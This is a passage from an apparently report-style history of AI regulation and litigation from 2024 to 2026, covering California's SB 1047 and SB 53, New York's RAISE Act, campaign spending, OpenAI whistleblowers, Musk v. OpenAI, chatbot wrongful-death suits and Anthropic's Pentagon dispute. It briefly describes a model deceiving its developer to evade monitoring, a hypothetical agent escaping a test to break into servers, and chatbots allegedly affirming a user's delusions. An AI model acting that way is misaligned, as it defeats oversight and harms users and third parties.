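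Supporters could point out that sixteen of the companies had already agreed in Seoul that May to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not control. SB 1047 required roughly the same conduct and added a penalty. Companies that meant to keep their promises would have had to pay for auditors and paperwork, and the bill would have restrained the rest. Wiener called it a "reasonable, light-touch bill", as Fortune (2024) reported. The weakness in the supporters' argument is that companies may promise much less once a court can enforce their promises.

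The opponents' best argument concerned open models. Meta publishes the parameters of its Llama models, so anyone can download and alter them, and researchers had shown that removing the safeguards cost little. Under the final text, a developer had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. It also had to take reasonable care that altered copies posed no unreasonable risk, unless someone else had spent more than $10 million on the alteration and so become a developer too. Universities and start-ups build on published models, but because nobody can recall parameters once they are public, the safest legal course might have been never to publish them. A supporter could answer that a model that really helps people commit mass murder should stay private. The two sides mostly disagreed about how soon such a model would exist.

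Opponents also disliked the phrase "reasonable care". Courts apply that standard to doctors by consulting a long record of medical practice, but frontier developers had no comparable record. OpenAI argued in an August letter that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so moving away would not exempt a company. Congress had also passed no rules for frontier models in the fifteen months since Altman asked it for a licensing agency.

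### Amendments and the veto

An early version of the bill required developers to determine, before training a model, whether they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. Developers that could not rule them out could still train the model but had to meet extra requirements, such as being able to shut it down promptly. Wiener later removed this step and applied the shutdown requirement to every covered model. In August he also dropped a proposed regulatory division and criminal penalties for false statements, and narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes, and Amodei then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill.

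The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had called an earlier version of the bill a strong framework for dealing with "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The phrase came from an open letter that current and former employees of AI companies had published that June. The White House had set such fears aside eight years earlier, but the committee cited them as the reason for the bill. Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins.

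Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that there was a problem to solve and that action should not wait for a major catastrophe. He objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computation, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

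The point about small models is sound, and Hooker had raised the same problem with compute thresholds. But it is a reason to cover more models, and SB 1047 partly addressed it by requiring a state agency to update the threshold every year from 2027. The point about settings applies to an algorithm that screens job applicants, but not to a model that can help with a pathogen, which is dangerous even in an ordinary chat window. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a bill with the same threshold and weaker provisions for updating it, so the threshold was probably not the deciding factor.

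### Washington and London change course

In January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's executive order, President Trump told agencies to find and undo measures taken under it that hindered American dominance in AI.

France hosted the next summit in Paris in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He also said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules serve the public or the company. Raji had made much the same point about licensing in 2023, from the opposite end of the political spectrum. About 60 countries signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the statement contained too little about national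 security. That same week the European Commission announced it was withdrawing a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and ministers said it would focus on crime and national security, not bias or free speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June and was told to serve as the industry's point of contact in government. Both kept testing for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the British institute kept funding research into loss of control. After the reversal, officials still largely acted on the warnings they could treat as security threats, but there was no longer an international forum for those warnings or, in the United States, any prospect of a federal duty on developers.

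### The attempt to block state laws

That left regulation to the states. In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause to Trump's budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The industry argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China. Opponents pointed out that Congress was offering no federal rules to replace the state laws it would suspend. Amodei wrote in the New York Times that the moratorium was far too blunt and proposed a national transparency standard instead.

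On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, voted to remove it once he had lost, so the margin makes the opposition look more united than it was. People worried about a catastrophe from superintelligence were a small part of the coalition, whose members shared only an interest in preserving state law. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the final push, wanted to protect children online and to save a state law protecting musicians from imitations of their voices. Republican governors and attorneys general of both parties objected to losing their powers.

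A second attempt failed later that year, again because of opposition in both parties, according to NOTUS. On 11 December, Trump instead signed an executive order that set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force would have to persuade a court that the law was unconstitutional or conflicted with a federal one. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI for it to conflict with. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed her state's frontier AI law eight days after Trump's order, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

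### What survived in California and New York

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group of academics that included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 it recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener turned these recommendations into SB 53, which the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls the "weaker sequel" to his earlier bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has the enacted text.

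New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took longer. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the last signature to 27 March 2026. Governor Hochul had complained that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she signed it only after lawmakers agreed to align it with California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the earlier version and replaces it with definitions copied almost word for word from the California law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists outside audits, whistleblower protection and higher fines among the provisions dropped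 from the proposal.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or in most categories $500 million in damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | As in SB 53 |
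| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Company sets its own standard, publishes it and must follow it | As in SB 53 |
| Release of a risky model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment | As in SB 53 |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required | Not required |
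| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | No provision |
| Renting out computing clusters | Must identify customers able to train a covered model | No provision | No provision |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

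SB 1047 would have held companies to a legal standard of conduct, while SB 53 mostly requires them to describe their conduct and then act as described. Some of this weakening came late in the drafting of SB 53. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a draft that set the revenue threshold for covered developers at $100 million and required them to disclose whether they could shut a model down. The enacted law raised the threshold to $500 million and has no clause on shutdown.

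Both state laws define catastrophic risk as mass death or damage from a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evades "the control of its frontier developer or user". Loss of control had previously appeared in the definitions of an executive order, which Trump could revoke in a day. Only a legislature, a court, or Congress by overriding them can undo the two state statutes.

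SB 53 defines a reportable incident much more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Loss of control of a model or theft of its parameters counts only if someone is killed or injured. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get round monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. If an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the developer might have nothing to report under SB 53's wording. SB 1047 would have given the developer three days to report any autonomous behaviour that nobody had requested and that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

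SB 53 goes beyond its predecessor in a few places. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, including unreleased ones. The law also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company's public reassurances can therefore become evidence against it. The law also makes large developers' voluntary frameworks enforceable by requiring the developers to follow them.

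The penalties are small, though. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that can receive it, while the EU's Act allows fines of up to 3%. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, and the penalty clause does not mention an injunction. The nonprofit groups that went to court in San Francisco in November 2026 had to rely on a different statute. The office that New York's law creates within the Department of Financial Services may matter more in time. Developers fund it, and it can issue rules that require further reports and disclosures.

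According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states. New York adopted the law's text, which weakened the industry's complaint about having to follow fifty different sets of state rules, at least for catastrophic risk.

### A call to prohibit superintelligence

Three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did political opponents such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, did not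 sign this one.

No legislature adopted such a prohibition in the months that followed, and the next major federal action on AI was Trump's order against state laws. This was largely because of politics, but the proposal was also hard to write into law. California could define a frontier model by the number of computing operations used to train it, but nobody had a test that would tell a company before training that the result would be superintelligent. The letter also included no way to measure consensus or public support, whereas the 2023 pause letter had at least specified a model and a number of months. The wide range of signatories mattered more for elections, because it made it politically safer for candidates in both parties to run against the industry.

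### What companies did about rules they had asked for

In May 2025, two years after proposing a licensing agency, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before release would be "disastrous". Two months earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers.

Companies can want federal rules and oppose state ones without contradiction, since they sell the same model everywhere. But a company gives up nothing by supporting a federal agency that Congress is unlikely to create. Its response to a bill that might pass is better evidence of what it will accept. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047 both before and after it was amended. On SB 53, OpenAI suggested that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a testing agreement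 with the federal government. Anthropic got SB 1047 weakened before giving it qualified support, and endorsed SB 53 outright. Anthropic's record is more favourable to regulation than the others', but SB 53 largely required what Anthropic was already doing and would have been a bigger burden for a less careful competitor.

### Campaign money

The dispute moved into elections in August 2025 with the launch of Leading the Future, a group of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums). It launched with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's firm, and wanted light national rules in place of state ones. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) explains that its backers copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 method, which was to build a very large fund, punish a few hostile candidates and support friendly ones in both parties. Bloomberg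 Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that the group planned to spend $125 million. By June 2026 it had raised more than $75 million and spent $23.5 million, according to WYSU (2026).

Its opponents set up Public First, which has one super PAC for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. The super PACs are tied to a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to disclose its donors (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that neither gift may be used to influence an election. The restriction probably matters less than it appears, because money earmarked for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC side,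 according to Sledge.

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who had written the RAISE Act with Senator Andrew Gounardes and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. Fortune (2026) reported that groups favouring AI safety spent $19 million to support him. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks together, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* attributed $15 million to Public First. The totals seem to differ because each outlet included different groups. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, whom no AI company had spent heavily to elect. In his victory speech, Lasher promised to take no cues from either side.

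Leading the Future got the result it wanted in the primary but suffered setbacks elsewhere. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days around the primary, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). NDTV Profit reported that Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million after protests by OpenAI employees.

By the November election Public First had spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, far less than the $140 million it had announced. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First backed won, as did 41 of the 48 that Leading the Future backed. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it put so much of its money into safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading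 the Future also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Wiener won a seat in the House with Public First's help.

None of this makes a federal law likely. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. A group that wants to prevent regulation needs only enough senators to block a bill, while Public First has to win over both chambers and the president.

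### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, twelve days after announcing its first gift to Public First Action, Anthropic dropped the best-known promise in its safety policy. Since September 2023 it had promised to pause if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces that promise with a published list of safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review. An appendix sets out commitments that depend on what Anthropic's competitors do.

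The company's main reason, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, so a developer that slows down alone falls behind while the others carry on. People worried about racing had described this prisoner's dilemma for years, and now a company in the race was giving it as a reason to keep going. OpenAI had moved the same way in April 2025, when it said it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable protection.

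Anthropic's reasoning was just as valid in 2023, when it made the pledge, but it had since become less likely that other companies would be bound too. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would set an example, and many companies did publish frameworks, but Congress had passed no law to hold them to a common standard. A careful company arguably does more good at the frontier than behind it, but every competitor can say the same of itself, and if they all act on that argument, none of them will stop. The pledge was also never as firm as its admirers supposed, because earlier versions of the policy let Anthropic revise key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones.

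SB 53 had been in force for eight weeks, but it did not prevent Anthropic from dropping the pledge. Even if the pledge had been in the framework that the law requires, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 1047 would have barred a company from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, with no exception for a developer whose competitors were ahead.

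## Company insiders and the first lawsuits, 2024 to spring 2026

The public knew that Anthropic had dropped its pledge because the company published the new policy. But a company can also weaken a promise quietly, by shortening a test or giving its safety staff less computing power, and then only its employees know. Outside researchers like Bostrom and Bengio could offer forecasts, but an employee could describe what the company had already done, and a senator or judge could ask for the documents.

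### The departures from OpenAI

Insiders at OpenAI had already tried to act once, in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave no examples, almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

People who left OpenAI in 2024 gave more detail. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman, and Jan Leike resigned in mid-May. They had led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team. Miles Brundage left in October and wrote that no frontier developer was ready for human-level AI.

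Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI in April, told the New York Times there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. Readers had no way to check that estimate. He also said that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without waiting for approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this and later confirmed it. The testing was a trivial matter compared with the catastrophe he predicted, but it showed that a safeguard had failed in practice.

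Few people spoke this openly, because doing so could cost them most of their savings. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company and never to mention the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he thought his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take the shares back. OpenAI released former employees from the promise and let them keep their shares. Until then, outsiders could have found former employees' silence reassuring, although it was partly a result of these agreements.

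On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A California committee later borrowed its phrase about human extinction for SB 1047. Eleven of the signatories had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’*. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024). The signatories asked companies to make four commitments.

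1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and don't punish such criticism by withholding money people have earned.
2. Give current and former employees an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. Support open criticism, and let employees raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
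4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories considered ordinary whistleblower law insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, according to The Spokesman-Review. Most of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated, so an engineer who thought a safety test had been too short had no legal violation to report. California's SB 53 later closed part of that gap.

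That September, William Saunders (2024), who had signed the letter, testified to the Senate that he had resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith that its leaders would make responsible decisions about human-level AI on their own. More usefully, he told the senators that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models. OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would protect its models from theft.

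This evidence came overwhelmingly from one company, and some of the people who gave it had moved to a competitor. Leike, for example, joined Anthropic two weeks after he resigned. The former employees could establish how a company treated its own safeguards when they got in the way of a product, but they were no better placed than Bengio to know whether superintelligence would escape control.

### Musk v. OpenAI

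Elon Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. He alleged that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had pretended to share his worries about AI to get his donations, and had then turned a charity into a business for their own profit. His AI company, xAI, joined the suit in November. The plaintiffs then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is under way. To get one, they had to show that they would probably win, that they would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair later, and that an order would be fair to both sides and in the public interest.

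On 4 March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused all four of the plaintiffs' requests in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*.

| What the plaintiffs wanted to stop | Legal basis | Why the judge refused |
|---|---|---|
| Telling investors not to fund OpenAI's competitors | Antitrust law (Sherman Act) | The evidence was mostly news articles, and xAI had raised over $11 billion anyway |
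| Sharing board members with Microsoft | Antitrust law (Clayton Act) | Both people had left OpenAI's board before the plaintiffs made this claim |
| Converting OpenAI into a for-profit company | Breach of charitable trust | It was a "toss-up" whether a trust existed |
| Deals in which OpenAI's directors had a financial interest | California's law on self-dealing | Musk was no longer a member of OpenAI, and the attorney general had not authorised him to sue |

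The third request was the important one. A charitable trust exists when someone gives money for a stated public purpose, and the recipient may use it only for that purpose. Musk had given more than $44 million but had no contract, so he relied on emails. In September 2017 he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI unless it firmly committed to remaining a nonprofit, and Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" OpenAI produced evidence that Musk had considered turning it into a for-profit company. In February 2025, while his motion was pending, he offered to buy its assets for $97.4 billion, which the judge thought weakened his claim of irreparable harm.

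But Gonzalez Rogers took the underlying complaint seriously. She agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a business does significant and irreparable harm, and she offered a trial on that issue in autumn 2025. Hunt, the Hawaii lawyer, failed that year because he could show no injury of his own. Musk's specific grievance as a donor was enough to get him to trial.

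In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, filed an amicus brief, which lets people who are not parties to a case offer the court information. They said that OpenAI had used its nonprofit structure to recruit them, and that Altman told staff in late 2020 that the nonprofit's oversight was "paramount" in putting safety and the public's benefit ahead of short-term profit. Their account linked the charitable promise to the safety of the technology more closely than anyone else's did.

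OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind much of the criticism it faced. During 2025 it sent subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had questioned its restructuring. Some were so small that the legal bills alone were a threat. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, the youth organisation that had sponsored SB 1047, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home while he was at dinner. It demanded his private messages about SB 53. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and that it was normal to ask who was funding the group. That is a fair reason to ask about money, but it doesn't explain the interest in SB 53, a bill about catastrophic risk that had nothing to do with Musk's donations.

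Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, six months after OpenAI completed its restructuring. Musk now wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the restructuring, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. On 18 May, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, and Gonzalez Rogers, who had the final decision, adopted it immediately.

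Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness should be given up. He sued on 5 August 2024, so the cut-off dates were in August 2021 and August 2022. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) lists a third date, November 2021, three years before he added Microsoft as a defendant. The jurors concluded that any harm he suffered came before those dates. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. International Business Times Australia also reported an appeal that summer, but it is in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

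Musk said he donated because of safety, but the court never had to decide whether OpenAI was developing AI safely. OpenAI's founding certificates said that its technology would benefit the public and that OpenAI would seek to share it openly "when applicable". The certificates set no safety standard, and many people who worry about misuse think publishing powerful models makes them more dangerous. Musk's lawyers called Russell as an expert witness, and Gonzalez Rogers told them that existential risk was outside the trial's scope.

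The case put insiders under oath. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for OpenAI's independent directors before they dismissed Altman, and that it accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. This accusation was much of the explanation the board had failed to give the public two years earlier.

### The attorneys general

Attorneys general Rob Bonta of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, were in a stronger position than Musk. State attorneys general supervise charities, so they could act without having donated to OpenAI. Goldman (2025) reported in April that more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, had asked both officials to intervene before the company could buy itself out of its nonprofit's control. In May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would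 keep control after all.

That September, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI about the suicide of a young Californian and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. Its chatbot had allegedly played a part in both, and they told the company that whatever safeguards it had were not working. On 28 October they said they would not oppose the restructuring, on conditions that included the following.

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
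- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and must ignore shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can require safeguards and can halt the release of a model.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year the nonprofit must have at least two other directors who don't sit on it either.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to these arrangements.

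Under the second condition, OpenAI's directors don't have to answer to shareholders for profits lost to a safety delay. Shareholders can normally complain that a director gave up profits without good reason. The committee can also block a risky release, which nobody can do under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But its members are OpenAI's own directors, most of the nonprofit's board also sits on the company's board, and the conditions don't say how dangerous a model must be before the committee has to act.

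The attorneys general obtained all this without going to trial or proving that OpenAI had broken any law. Investors had made billions of dollars conditional on the restructuring, and a long dispute with the officials who could contest it would have put that money at risk. The experts' letter and the deaths added to the pressure, and Musk's suit may have too.

### Chatbots as defective products

Families of people who died after long conversations with chatbots began suing in 2024. Their lawsuits concerned harm that had already happened, so they did not need a court to accept any forecast about AI. They used claims that people have long brought against makers of cars and medicines.

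Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken, and causing harm as a result. Judges have to decide how much care is reasonable, and one well-known test comes from an American judge, Learned Hand, in 1947. A precaution is required if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

To use invented numbers, suppose an extra month of testing costs $20 million and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would cost $10 billion. The expected saving is $100 million, so skipping the test is negligent. If the chance is 0.1%, the saving is only $10 million, and skipping the test is reasonable. For a catastrophe, whether skipping the test is negligent depends on a probability that surveys of AI researchers could not settle. For chatbots, companies can count the users who may be at risk. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15%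 of its users each week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people.

Under product liability, a maker can be liable if a defect in its product's design injures someone, even if the maker was careful. This makes a plaintiff's task easier, but it applies only to products, and a company can argue that a chatbot provides a service or produces speech. Failure to warn is a claim that a seller knew or should have known about a danger that users would not recognise, and did not tell them. Plaintiffs can bring it under either negligence or product liability, and the outcome can depend on what employees knew and whom they told.

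Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024, at age 14. He had spent months talking to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. In October, Garcia sued the chatbot's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which had employed both men and licensed the company's technology. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech.

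On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. Google stayed in the case because it might have supplied a component of the product or knowingly helped its maker. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. In November 2025 Character Technologies stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on undisclosed terms.

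*Raine v. OpenAI* relied much more on insiders. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued in a San Francisco state court that August. They alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody stepped in. They also alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety testing for the model, GPT-4o, into one week to launch it a day before a Google event. Employees had complained about the rushed testing to the Washington Post in 2024, and such complaints had led to a Senate hearing. The parents' lawyers cited them, along with the resignations of Sutskever and Leike, as evidence of what OpenAI knew before Adam died.

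The parents amended their suit in October to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on conversations about suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its safeguards in violation of the terms of use, and that he had shown signs of risk long before he used ChatGPT. The company introduced parental controls a month after the suit began. The case had not reached a jury by spring 2026.

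Lawyers soon extended the argument to people who had never used the chatbot. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Both estates sued OpenAI. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the suit for Adams joined a dozen other cases against the company in California's courts. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, allowed the suit for Soelberg to proceed separately, without ruling on whether OpenAI was at fault. Adams's case matters for catastrophic risk because most victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would never have used the model responsible.

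Later plaintiffs can cite the Garcia ruling against the arguments that a chatbot is not a product and that the First Amendment requires dismissing the case at the start. Other judges don't have to follow it, because Conway is a trial judge and the case settled before an appeals court reviewed her decision. Neither Garcia nor Raine resolved how a family can prove that a chatbot caused a suicide, which may have several causes. Both cases are about compensation after a death, so they offer little help to someone who wants a judge to stop a company before anyone is hurt.

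Such suits have nevertheless become common. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more against OpenAI in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in the same week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic went to court to defend its safety limits on the use of Claude, its AI model. It had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and had been the first frontier company to put its models on classified networks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the company refused to let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful use". On 27 February, three days after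 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced they were removing the company from the government's supply chain. Hegseth formally designated it a "supply chain risk" on 3 March.

The Pentagon had a serious argument. Elected officials and the law normally decide what the military may do, and a supplier that can train a model to refuse an order has a power that a truck maker lacks. But the Pentagon could have bought from another company, and the designation also barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

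Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the "supply chain risk" designation while the case proceeded. Its judges saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" to weigh against the military's needs during an active conflict, the Washington Examiner reported in *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

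The final rulings also conflicted. On 27 August Lin set aside the designation made under the first statute, which requires a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. A supplier that openly enforces the terms of its contract does not fit that description. She called the government's record of its reasons "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

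On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant under this law. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the reasoning could apply to any that sells to the government. However, the statute also requires an official to find a significant risk and conclude that no milder measure is reasonably available.

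On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A think tank aligned with Trump urged the judges to refuse, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI in support of the Pentagon's case (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

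## Incidents and new warnings, April to September 2026

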